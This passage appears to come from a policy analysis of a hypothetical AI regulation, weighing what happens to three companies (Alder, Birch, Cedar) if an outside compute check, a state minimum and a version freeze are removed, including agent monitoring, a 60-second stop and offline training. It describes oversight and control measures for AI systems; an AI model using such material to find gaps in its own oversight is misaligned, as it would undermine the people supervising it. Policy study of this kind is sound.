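Without the outside check, the agency would still receive the training logs but would have nobody to redo the calculation, so Birch's figure of 1.87 would go uncorrected. Birch would avoid fines of $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion over a year. A larger fine wouldn't help, because Birch gave notice on time and believes its own figure.

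Without the state minimum, the approach would fail for Alder, which would have the lightest duties of the three companies despite having been the most candid. It would secure its model weights, but its research agents would keep their internet access. Birch and Cedar would also lose some protections, such as the 60-second stop, but their own promises are specific enough for a court to enforce.

Without the version freeze, Cedar's case partly fails. The state minimum still requires Cedar to monitor its agents and keep training offline, but the largest run continues before anyone outside the company has checked that the monitoring works. If the legislature also removed the state minimum, Cedar's only remaining duty concerning that run would be to consider stopping it.
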